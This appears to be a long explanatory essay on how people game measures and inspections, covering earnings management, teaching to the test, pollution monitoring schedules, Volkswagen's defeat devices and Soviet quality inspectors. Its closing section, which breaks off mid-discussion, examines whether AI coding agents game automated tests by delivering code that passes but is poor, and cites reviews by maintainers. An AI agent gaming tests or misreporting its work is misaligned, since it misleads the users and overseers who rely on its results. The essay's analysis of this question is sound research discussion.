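Companies can move some targets, such as analysts' forecasts. Four-fifths of the executives in the 2005 survey gave analysts some earnings guidance, and most of those interviewed guided them to a figure below the company's internal target. A company that talks the forecast down by two cents can land just above it without changing its accounts or its business.

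Zero is a fixed target, but the way researchers scale earnings may mislead there. To compare companies of different sizes, they divide earnings by something like the share price. Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued that this can create a gap by itself, because investors put a lower price on companies that lose money. If one company earns one cent a share and trades at $10, and another loses one cent and trades at $2, their scaled earnings are 0.001 and −0.005. The loss ends up farther from zero than the profit, so small losses get spread out while small profits stay bunched near zero. Durtschi and Easton also blamed the way researchers chose their samples. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, defended the original interpretation, partly by pointing to surveys in which executives say that companies manage earnings. Taxes may also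 contribute, since they shrink profits towards zero.

*Earnings management and accounting income aggregation* tests whether the jump at zero in reported earnings comes from managers working to a date or from dividing earnings by share price. A year made of four consecutive quarters can end in any quarter, but only one of the four possible years is the company's official financial year. Dividing by share price should distort all four, while managers have most reason to adjust the official one. The jump was stronger in the official year, as one would expect if managers were working to the date.

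The jump then disappeared in the United States. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, date the change to soon after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives certify their accounts and tightened the supervision of auditors. The timing also supports the earnings-management explanation, because companies that lose money presumably still had lower share prices after 2002. It is less clear whether the Act caused the change. *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2022) considers the dotcom boom and a gradual decline as rival explanations. Europe introduced comparable rules in 2006, but the jump has persisted there, according to Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024).

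The discontinuity's disappearance also doesn't show that American managers stopped managing earnings. *Discontinuities in earnings and earnings change distributions after J-SOX implementation* cites earlier research in which accrual management fell after the Act while real earnings management rose. Clawbacks later seem to have prompted the same switch. Real earnings management may produce a less sharp discontinuity because managers must choose discounts and budget cuts before the year ends, when they can only guess the final profit, whereas they can adjust an accounting estimate after they have seen it.

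Roychowdhury looked directly for real earnings management in 21,758 annual results of American companies from 1987 to 2001. He estimated what each company would normally spend given its sales, industry and year, and examined those that had just avoided a loss, with profits below half a per cent of assets. Their spending on research, advertising and overheads was lower than other companies' by 5.9 per cent of assets, and their production costs were higher by 5 per cent, which is consistent with discounting and overproduction. When he compared them only with companies that had fairly small profits or losses, the differences shrank to 1.8 and 2.8 per cent. Bad trading conditions could explain some of this, but companies with worse results mostly showed less of it. The evidence that companies did the same to meet analysts' forecasts was weaker.

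### Salespeople and the end of the quarter

In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Paul Oyer (1998) found that manufacturers' sales tended to be high at the end of the financial year and low at the start of the next. Because companies end their financial years in different months, he could separate the effect of the deadline from that of Christmas or the summer. He attributed the pattern to salespeople and executives whose pay depends on annual quotas.

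*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a large business software vendor whose commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales in the quarter. Suppose the rate is 5 per cent on the first $1 million of the quarter and 15 per cent after that. A salesperson who closes one $1 million deal in each of two quarters earns $100,000. If both deals close in the same quarter, the commission is $200,000. The salesperson can therefore offer the second customer 20 per cent off to sign early and still earn $170,000. That is $70,000 more than the salesperson would have earned by waiting, but the discount costs the company $200,000 in revenue.

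Larkin found that salespeople gave larger discounts in quarters when they stood to gain from closing a deal, and estimated that this cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. The gaming hurts the company, but its shareholders might see only a strong quarter.

### Inflating earnings when nobody is fooled

Jeremy Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, argued that managers may keep inflating earnings even if everyone knows they do it and investors could subtract the expected amount.

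A simplified version of the argument uses the company above. Suppose that borrowing b cents a share from next year costs b + b²/8 cents when next year comes, so borrowing two costs 2.5. Investors cannot see b. They expect some amount b̂ and subtract it from reported earnings, and each remaining cent adds five cents to the share price. The manager cares about lasting value, but also gives today's share price a tenth as much weight. The manager therefore chooses b to maximise

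0.1 × 5(b − b̂) − b²/8

The answer is b = 2, whatever investors expect. Investors who understand the manager's position will expect this and subtract two cents from reported earnings. They price the shares correctly, but the company still wastes half a cent a share every year.

Honesty would not help the manager, because investors would subtract two cents from the honest figure too, and the shares would trade ten cents too low. On the manager's scale, inflating as expected scores −0.5, while honesty scores −1. If investors could know that no one was inflating, the score would be 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which honesty scores worse because investors correctly expect the manager to inflate.

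Several of the executives whom Graham and colleagues interviewed said that every company manages earnings, by which they meant legally. In the executives' account, investors therefore assume that any healthy company can find an extra cent or two, and that a company that misses by a cent must have run out of ways to find it. One finance chief compared a miss to seeing one cockroach and assuming there are hundreds more behind the walls.

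Stein's argument applies only to actions that investors cannot see. A cut in a research budget usually appears in the accounts, and investors can value the company lower for it, but a postponed repair or a discount to a large customer may not show. The argument also assumes that managers care about today's share price. A principal who corrects a score for the usual amount of gaming may get an accurate estimate, but the correction does not prevent the waste that gaming causes.

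### Would reporting less often help?

Companies in the United States filed half-yearly reports from 1955 until 1970, when quarterly reports replaced them. On 5 May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting companies return to half-yearly reports. Under the proposal, a company could replace its three quarterly reports with one six-month report, and would still file an annual report (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). It would have to opt in each year; otherwise it would report quarterly. The SEC wants to reduce short-term thinking and the cost of being a listed company, according to *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework* (Adams, Lesmes and colleagues, 2026).

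Three professional bodies, including the CFA Institute, warned that investors would know less and pay more, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the proposal, counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99 per cent of them hostile, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). The rule was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when a group of professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms.

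Reporting every six months instead of every quarter would remove some reasons for gaming. Moving a sale from April to March would gain nothing, since both months fall in the same half-year, and a good quarter could offset a bad one before the company reports. But companies would still face deadlines at the end of June and December, and each would matter more. Even annual deadlines can lead to gaming, since the companies in Roychowdhury's study were apparently trying to avoid reporting annual losses.

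The proposal may not remove the quarterly target. Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that switch to keep publishing quarterly results, at least at first, because investors want them and some lenders require them. Analysts could then keep forecasting each quarter's earnings, and a company could still miss a forecast by two cents.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has cited Britain, which stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014. Companies could still publish them, Thomson Reuters notes. A 2017 study by Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found that fewer than one in ten British companies had stopped by the end of 2015, and that those companies did not invest noticeably more than the rest. It also found that requiring the reports, from 2007, had not noticeably reduced investment. But companies chose for themselves whether to stop. The British reports were also often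 short descriptions without full accounts, so dropping them was a smaller change than the one the SEC proposes.

Evidence from the United States points the other way. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam, 2018) examined companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, and found that investment fell substantially after they began to report more often. But those companies' investors had not previously had quarterly figures. Investors now have had them for more than fifty years, and the British experience suggests that most companies would keep supplying them even if they were allowed to stop.

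## Teaching to the test: gains that do not carry over

A company that pulls sales into this quarter leaves the next one short, and a school can do something similar with test scores. If a teacher secretly corrects her pupils' answer sheets, next year's teacher takes over a class that knows less than its scores suggest, and the scores then seem to fall. Teaching to the test includes cheating like this, but most of it is legal and less drastic. It also includes moving lesson time to tested subjects and coaching pupils on the form of the questions. These practices have very different effects on what pupils learn.

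### Time, coaching and cheating

*Unintended Consequences of Test-Based Accountability* (2003) examines Kentucky's school tests in the 1990s, which covered some subjects in grades 4, 7 and 11 and others in grades 5, 8 and 11. Teachers tended to spend more time on the subjects tested in their grade. An extra hour of maths probably teaches some maths, so this kind of teaching to the test raises real learning in the tested subject, but students learn less in whichever subject lost the hour.

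Coaching is narrower. If a test always shows a rectangle with two sides labelled and asks for its area, pupils can learn to multiply the two numbers without learning what area is. A little coaching is useful, because a pupil who has never seen the answer sheet may score lower than her knowledge warrants. Beyond that, coaching raises marks only on questions of the same form, and cheating raises marks without teaching anything.

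Nobody has cleanly measured how much each of these contributes, but researchers have estimated how much pupils learn when schools are under pressure to raise scores. A National Academies panel looked at outside tests that carried no rewards, such as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state. The panel put the average gain from school accountability at about 0.08 standard deviations (Education Week, 2011), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 53rd. Researchers disagree about whether even this gain is typical. Loveless (2005) contrasts two sharply critical studies by Audrey Amrein and David Berliner with work by Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb, who found larger NAEP gains in states with stronger accountability.

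### Checking with a second test

Score inflation occurs when test scores rise by more than pupils' knowledge of the subject. Suppose a maths curriculum has 1,000 topics and a pupil knows 600 of them, spread evenly. The official test always draws on the same 100 topics, so she scores 60 per cent. Her teacher notices the pattern and drills her on those 100 until she knows them all. Her score rises to 100 per cent, but she now knows 640 topics, so a test drawn from the whole curriculum would give her 64 per cent. Four points of the gain are real and 36 are inflation. If the drilling also made her forget 40 other topics, all 40 points are inflation.

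Researchers detect score inflation by comparing gains on the official test with gains on a second test that teachers have no reason to prepare for, much as engineers use held-out tests on AI agents. Daniel Koretz pointed out in Education Week (2008) that inflating scores requires knowing something about this year's test, such as its content, format or scoring. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that matching the test to the curriculum does not prevent inflation. In the example above, all 100 drilled topics belong to the curriculum.

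Kentucky is one of the worst known cases. The state rewarded schools whose results improved enough on its own test, KIRIS, and scores rose quickly. Education Week (1994) reported that the fourth-grade index rose from 26.4 to 33.2 in one year, on a scale where 100 would mean that virtually every pupil was proficient. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the improvement was real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS and not at all on NAEP. Between 1992 and 1996, maths scores rose on both tests, but roughly four times as much on KIRIS.

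In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky's teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. But the state's reading scores on the national test, NAEP, rose between 1994 and 1998. Excluding pupils with disabilities from NAEP could have produced that rise, but a researcher who adjusted for the excluded pupils found the gain as large as first reported, according to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*. Pupils may have learned more reading under the reforms than the first two years of results suggested.

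Richard Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores thin, and thinks researchers have played down deliberate cheating by educators. He criticises a 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues of a school district that switched to a new test. Third-graders' maths scores fell by about half a school year after the switch, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave pupils the old test, and these pupils scored about half a year below earlier pupils who had prepared for it. Phelps objects that the study named neither the district nor the tests. This makes the study hard to check, but the objection is much weaker against the Kentucky comparison.

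The gap between state tests and NAEP has since narrowed but not closed. The latest comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), matched 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. State scores rose by an average of 0.046 standard deviations every two years, while NAEP scores fell by 0.005. At that rate, a state that kept the same test for ten years would report about a quarter of a standard deviation more progress than NAEP. The difference may not all be inflation. State tests follow what the state's schools are supposed to teach, so pupils may have improved more on that material than on what NAEP covers.

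In 1996 Chicago's school system began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards to hold back low-scoring pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8. Brian Jacob used individual pupils' records to adjust for changes in who attended the schools, as he explains in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. In his full study, published in 2005, he estimated that by 2000 scores on the high-stakes test were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.2 in reading than expected from earlier trends. Scores on a state test that mattered much less to the same schools showed no comparable gain. Jacob attributed most of the improvement to skills specific to the high-stakes test and to pupils trying harder on it. He also found that teachers moved time away from science and social studies, and that schools placed more pupils in special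 education.

### Finding the cheats in Chicago

Some of Chicago's gains were fraudulent. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. They had pupils' answers to every question from 1993 to 2000, but could not check the answer sheets for rubbed-out answers. Instead, they looked for classrooms that showed two signs of cheating at once.

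One sign was a large gain that vanished the next year. For each class, Jacob and Levitt ranked the gain against all other classes in the same grade and subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class scores 1.71 if it is at the 95th percentile this year and its pupils gain at only the 10th percentile next year. It scores 1.15 if a good teacher takes it to the 95th percentile and its pupils then make average progress. A class that is average in both years scores 0.5.

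The other sign was a strange pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same answers to a run of questions for half the class. Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to arise by chance, and for answers that matched too closely across pupils, especially on only some of the questions. They also looked for classes that missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

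Suspicious answer patterns and large gains that later vanish can each occur without cheating. Among classes with ordinary answer patterns, the two were only weakly related, but among classes with the most suspicious answers, large vanishing gains were much more common. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship into the suspicious range and counted the classes in excess of that projection as cheating. This gave 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms, depending on the cutoffs. When they altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who corrects six answers for half the class, the method missed more than 40 per cent of these classes.

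In spring 2002, the school system let them check their suspicions. A few weeks after the official test, more than 100 classrooms took a second test under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. The table shows the gain since the previous spring, in the test's standard score units.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
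| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

A typical Chicago class gained 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths on the official test. In the second row, cheating had made poor teaching look average. The third row shows that large gains can be real and that the method could separate them from false ones.

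Cheating rose after the 1996 reforms, but only in low-achieving classrooms, where more pupils and schools risked missing the thresholds. It was about 50 per cent more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The city closed and restaffed no elementary schools on probation during these years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

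A second test taken in the same year can't show whether pupils will still know the material when they need it. The best evidence on that comes from the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors and then requires them to take follow-on courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

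Random assignment prevents schools from sorting pupils between teachers, which is a problem for most research on teachers. In ordinary schools, Jesse Rothstein found that fifth-grade teachers appeared to have large effects on their pupils' fourth-grade scores. They can't have caused those scores, so the apparent effects must have come from sorting. Carrell and West ran the same check at the academy and found no such effect.

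Every section of introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam at the same time. Each professor marks a different exam question for all students, so a lenient marker cannot favour his own class. But the professors all see the exam in advance and can choose how closely to teach to it. Afterwards, all students, including those in the humanities, must take a second calculus course, along with statistics, physics and several kinds of engineering.

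Carrell and West estimated two effects for each calculus professor. One, λ₁, is how much the professor raised students' results in introductory calculus. The other, λ₂, is how much the same professor raised those students' results in the later courses, which other people mostly taught. The two effects were about equally large. A professor one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised the corresponding results by about 0.05 standard deviations. Carrell and West then split the later effect into two parts:

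λ₂ = ρλ₁ + φ

Here ρ is the share of the calculus gain that lasts, and φ is anything useful the professor taught that the calculus exam did not measure. By definition φ is uncorrelated with λ₁, so ρ equals the covariance of λ₁ and λ₂ divided by the variance of λ₁. That is −0.0004/0.0028, or about −0.14. If the gains lasted in full, ρ would be 1.

The point estimate implies that a professor who raises calculus results by 0.05 standard deviations lowers later results by 0.007, which is close to zero. If that is right, almost all of a professor's lasting influence is in φ, which the calculus exam cannot measure. But the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the covariance runs from −0.0051 to 0.0043, and the value expected if the gains persisted fully, 0.0028, is well within it. Carrell and West conclude that professors who excel in the current course harm their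 students' later work, but this estimate alone does not establish that.

Their comparison of different kinds of professor is more persuasive. Professors with more than three years' teaching experience ranked 0.79 standard deviations lower than newer colleagues on the calculus measure and 0.66 higher on the measure of later results. Both differences were statistically significant. Students gave higher ratings to professors who raised calculus results and lower ratings to those who raised later results. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked seventh for calculus results and sixth in students' ratings, so a department that promoted people on either of those measures would have rated that professor highly.

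The reason for the pattern is less clear. Newer professors may stick to the exam material while experienced ones teach more broadly. Students who do well with a professor who teaches to the test may overestimate their ability and study less afterwards. Carrell and West also suggest that students with a disappointing calculus mark may work harder later. If so, some of the professors who looked best in the long run did so because of their students' later effort, not because of better teaching.

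### Teachers and adult earnings

Most of a schoolteacher's effect on test scores fades quickly too. Carrell and West cite one study in which a fifth of the effect remained after a year. In another study they cite, about half remained after one year, and the effect on maths scores was gone after two.

A gain that disappears from later tests may still have done some good. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) linked the school records of about 2.5 million children in a large American city to tax records. Pupils who spent one year with a teacher one standard deviation better at raising scores earned about 1.3 per cent more at age 28 and were more likely to attend college, even though the effect on their test scores had mostly faded within a few years. Those teachers may also have taught habits that employers value but later tests do not measure.

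These pupils were not randomly assigned to teachers. Chetty and colleagues checked their results against what happened when teachers moved between schools, but Rothstein disputed that check. Even if the results are right, they come mostly from a period when little depended on the scores, so a teacher whose pupils did well had probably taught them well. If the city had started to pay teachers for high scores, the scores would probably have predicted pupils' later earnings less well, by Goodhart's law.

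### When to announce what will be tested

One response to coaching is to make the test unpredictable. Carrell and West mention a proposal by Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to write entirely new questions for every test. But Edward Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argued that it is sometimes better to say in advance what a test will cover. He compared the choice to policing a road. If there are too few patrols to deter speeding everywhere, announcing where they are at least slows drivers in those places. The same reasoning applies to checking at random times.

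Suppose a course has 100 topics, the test covers 20, and a pupil earns 10 points for each tested topic she knows. If the school keeps the 20 secret, learning any one topic earns 2 points on average. A quick pupil, who finds a topic worth learning if it earns more than 1 point, learns all 100, while a struggling pupil, who needs more than 5, learns none. If the school announces the 20 topics, each of those earns 10 points and the rest earn nothing, so both pupils learn only the 20. The announcement therefore leads the struggling pupil to learn 20 more topics and the quick pupil to learn 80 fewer.

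Keeping the tested topics secret works better when rewards are stronger. If each tested topic earns 30 points, learning an unannounced topic is worth 6 points on average, which is enough for even the struggling pupil to learn all 100. Lazear's case for announcing the topics is therefore strongest where learning is hard and rewards are weak, as may be true for young children or pupils who have fallen far behind. It also depends on pupils actually learning the topics they prepare for. That is fairly likely when they have a list of topics, but less so when a teacher has an advance copy of the exam and can drill the answers.

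## Work that only has to pass inspection

Drivers who know where the police are can slow down there and speed up afterwards. Workers who know when or how an inspector will look can likewise behave well only at that time or under those conditions. This is hard to study because the record of good behaviour usually comes from the inspections themselves, so finding out what happens the rest of the time requires a second set of measurements.

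### One day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much particulate matter, meaning fine dust and soot, the outdoor air may contain. Many of its monitoring sites draw air through a filter, which a technician must collect and a laboratory must analyse. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run one day in six. It let many sites run one day in six, and each year it published the next year's sampling dates on its website.

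Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and recorded how much airborne particles dimmed the sunlight, in squares ten kilometres across. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, pollution between 2001 and 2013 was on average 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was similar across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored one.

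A six-day cycle is convenient for research because hardly anything else follows one. The monitored day moves through the week, so weekend traffic cannot explain the gap, and the weather has no six-day rhythm. Adjusting for weather, season, weekday and site left the estimate unchanged. Zou also looked for a gap where nobody had a reason to create one. He found none around sites that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. Finally, he followed 490 one-in-six sites that closed. The gap around them was about 2.1 per cent while they operated and disappeared after they closed, whereas a gap caused by a satellite quirk or a natural cycle would have continued.

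After the closures, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and barely changed on the others. This suggests that people had been reducing pollution on monitored days, not shifting it to the other five. The monitors therefore did a little good on one day in six, but made the other five look cleaner than they were.

The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's average in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If a 7 per cent gap lasted all year, a county with a true average of 15.5 would record about 14.6 and pass. The real error would usually be smaller, because the gap appeared only when pollution had recently been high.

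It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges whole counties, and a county that fails faces stricter factory permits and may lose federal road money. A single factory gains little by cutting its pollution alone and seldom sees last month's readings. Local officials do see them, and they also issue "Action Day" warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that officials were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, too few to explain the whole gap, but it shows that officials respond to the monitoring schedule. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can choose when to run. Coal plants often run around the clock and have much less choice.

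### The inspector general looks again

In September 2025 the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published its own analysis, *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*. The analysis used estimates of ground-level pollution for 2014 to 2020 that combined satellite, weather and monitor data. The table shows how much higher pollution was when each kind of site was not recording.

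| Site's schedule | Zou, 2001–2013 | EPA Office of Inspector General, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | No gap | About 4% |
| One day in three | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant | About 9% |
| One day in six | 1.6% | Inconclusive |

The two studies disagree about the daily sites and the one-in-three sites. They cover different years and measure pollution differently, but Zou's design is stronger. The inspector general's national comparison looked only at whether a site was recording, without adjusting for season or location, and it included wildfires and other exceptional events. The published calendar cannot explain the 4 per cent figure, because daily sites have no scheduled days off. They stop recording for repairs, breakdowns or maintenance. Local agencies could schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air, as the inspector general suggests, but a storm or fire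 might also both pollute the air and disable the monitor.

A site-by-site comparison is more informative. Of 423 sites with intermittent schedules, 151 had significantly dirtier air when their monitors were off, and only 17 had cleaner air. Among 609 daily sites the numbers were 22 and 24, about what one would expect if nobody were timing emissions. Across both groups, 31 sites that appeared to meet the current limit would have failed it if their readings had been adjusted for the difference between on and off days.

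The inspector general stressed that these results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses with the inspector general. The inspector general did cite one suspicious case. Texas had given a company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and a news organisation alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access but withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

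The inspector general recommended that the EPA stop publishing the calendar and regularly screen sites against satellite or other independent data. The EPA stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024 and promised a screening tool by the end of January 2026.

Withholding the calendar probably won't achieve much by itself, because it still goes to state and local agencies, which face penalties if their area fails. If the six-day cycle continues, anyone who learns one date can work out the rest. Random dates would prevent that but would complicate the technicians' rounds. Continuous monitors leave no scheduled gap, and they now cost about $22,000 a year each, compared with $41,000 for filter monitors. By 2023, 20 per cent of fine-particle sites still ran intermittently, down from 58 per cent in 2014.

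### Cars that were clean only in the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that kept emissions within the limit during official tests and let them rise far above it in normal driving, according to Environmental Health News' *Volkswagen executives convicted in emissions fraud as fallout from diesel scandal continues*. A surprise inspection would not have caught this, because any car would have passed on any day as long as the test followed the standard procedure. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

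Volkswagen admitted the tampering in September 2015. In May 2025, a German court convicted four former managers, one of whom received four and a half years in prison. The fraud cost drivers €2.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025) reports that it cost the company more than €30 billion and that the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, settled with the company for €11.2 million. Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, was to pay €4.1 million towards damage of about €300 million, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026). In October 2026, a court ruled the shareholders' approval of Stadler's settlement invalid.

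### Inspectors who stayed in the factory

The Soviet defence ministry kept its own inspectors in the factories that supplied it, rather than relying on visits. These inspectors could reject goods.

Soviet factories had their own quality departments, but these had little independence. At one armament factory, the head of quality refused to pass defective goods without a written order from the director. The director gave the order, then sacked the head of quality two months later. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) describes this case from the Soviet archives, which also record many of the military inspectors' disputes. The defence ministry paid these inspectors, and they could enter any part of a factory, day or night, and read its production records. By 1940 the inspectors and their staff numbered 20,281, according to *Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000).

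Military inspectors were much stricter than the factories' own quality departments. In the first nine months of 1940, the quality department at one munitions factory scrapped 2.7 per cent of its shell cases, and the military inspectors then scrapped another 10.5 per cent. In early 1934, a gun factory in Tula presented 3,000 carbines for inspection a total of 23,000 times, or nearly eight times each on average. At two armament factories in 1946 and 1947, inspectors rejected more than 40 per cent of output. Rejections could make a factory miss its plan, and its managers and workers could then lose their bonuses.

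But the army needed weapons, so its inspectors could not keep rejecting them. At one tank factory in 1942, only 7 per cent of the tanks they accepted had no recorded defects. By 1945 the figure was 49 per cent, though much of the improvement probably came as the factory, which had recently moved away from the front, gained experience. Across the industry in July 1943, the army accepted 99 per cent of the tanks it received, many of them after repeated tests.

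Markevich and Harrison describe this compromise with a small model. In each period the army expects quality to be γ points higher than last time, and it rejects a share of the goods equal to β times the shortfall. The factory would choose quality q₀ if left alone, and adds α points for each percentage point of output rejected in the previous period. Quality and rejections settle at

r = βγ and q = q₀ + αβγ

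Suppose q₀ is 60 out of 100, γ is 20, β is 0.8 and α is 0.5. The army then rejects 16 per cent of output indefinitely, and quality settles at 68, well below the 88 the army keeps asking for. If the army stopped rejecting goods, quality would fall back to 60, so it must keep rejecting some to hold quality above that level. But if it raises rejection beyond a certain point, the two sides overreact to each other and quality swings up and down.

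Military inspectors gave way on dates more easily than on quality. In 1944 a military inspector and a factory director signed a telegram reporting that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 per cent of its April programme, although they knew that the figure included part of May's. Their superiors in the army and the industry had approved this. A defence official said he had allowed similar arrangements to keep the plan from breaking down and to supply the troops. Party auditors uncovered many such false reports, but military inspectors had exposed only two of them. This leniency may sometimes have helped durability, since it is better to receive a sound tank two weeks late than a defective one on time. According to emigrants' accounts that Harrison and Simonov cite, inspectors in civilian industry, who depended on the factory for their pay, commonly relaxed their quality standards as the end of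 the month approached.

Factories also tried to win over the military inspectors. In 1933 the security police reported that defence factories commonly kept bonus funds for inspectors and usually paid them according to how much output they accepted. The ministry banned such rewards in 1934. In 1938 the defence minister forbade inspectors to accept flats, furniture and cars, and another ban followed in 1939, so the earlier ones had evidently not worked. Yet Markevich and Harrison found only one documented case of attempted bribery. In 1936 a director offered cash to get substandard aerial munitions for Spain accepted. Inspectors may have become harder to bribe as their pay improved, or the evidence may be in files that remain secret.

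Harrison and Simonov conclude that the system "worked, but not well". It produced good weapons, but it relied on making a lot of them and rejecting many, and on defence factories getting the best staff and materials. Mikhail Gorbachev extended a similar system to civilian industry in the 1980s, but it was ineffective. Harrison and Simonov point out that factories could not all have first choice.

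### Hidden defects and latent defects

In 1939 party auditors reported that an aircraft factory had used iron rivets in place of chrome-molybdenum ones, with the silent consent of the military inspectors. This was a hidden defect, since people at the factory knew about it. An honest inspector who watched the riveting could have stopped the substitution, but one who saw only the finished aircraft might have missed it.

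A latent defect is one that no reasonable inspection at delivery would reveal, and the maker may not know about it. Weapons are especially prone to them. Markevich and Harrison class weapons as "experience goods", the economist Philip Nelson's term for products whose quality is easier to learn by using them than by examining them first. Firing a shell destroys it, so an inspector can test only a sample. If 2 per cent of a batch are duds and the inspector fires 50, there is a 36 per cent chance that all 50 work. Even when they do, the inspector learns little about how the remaining shells will fire after ten years in a damp store. During the war, about 12 per cent of Soviet tank losses had technical causes, according to research by Arsenii Ermolov that Markevich and Harrison cite. The records do not separate faults that inspectors knowingly let through from faults that nobody could have found.

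A better check can expose a hidden defect by the day of delivery. The inspector can come unannounced, test a car on an ordinary road, or watch the work being done. None of these checks reveals a latent defect, which shows up only in use, so the buyer also needs a way to hold the maker responsible after delivery, such as a warranty.

In practice the two kinds of defect overlap. A maker that will never pay for late failures has little reason to look for them, and can truthfully say at delivery that it knows of none. When a rivet fails after two years, the buyer may be unable to prove whether someone substituted the metal or made an honest mistake. If the remedy requires proof of concealment, the buyer would then get nothing, even if the maker had cheated.

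## What AI agents deliver when they are graded at the end

An AI agent can hand in a program that passes every test but fails in use or is hard for the next person to change. Since 2025, several research groups have checked agents' work a second time by asking people to review it, running tests the agent had not seen, or making the agent build on its own earlier code. The second check usually gives a worse result than the first, but this alone doesn't show that the agents gamed the first one.

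### Three explanations for a good score and poor work

Suppose an agent fixes a bug and the tests pass, but it has pasted the same twenty lines into four places. If it could have written something tidier but skipped the effort because the tests would pass anyway, that would be gaming. It may instead lack the skill to write anything tidier, like Bevan and Hood's honest triers. Or perhaps nobody told it that other people would have to maintain the code. Most human programmers would assume so, but an agent that supplies exactly what a vague brief asked for is not gaming it, any more than a freelancer would be.

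If the agent lacked instructions, supplying them should close most of the gap. If it lacked skill, instructions will help little, but a more capable model should do better. The clearest evidence of gaming is that the agent produced better work and then discarded it, or that its notes show it knew it was telling the user something false. These explanations overlap, because an agent trained mostly on automated tests may have learned to neglect whatever the tests miss, even where it could do better.

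### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent proposes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

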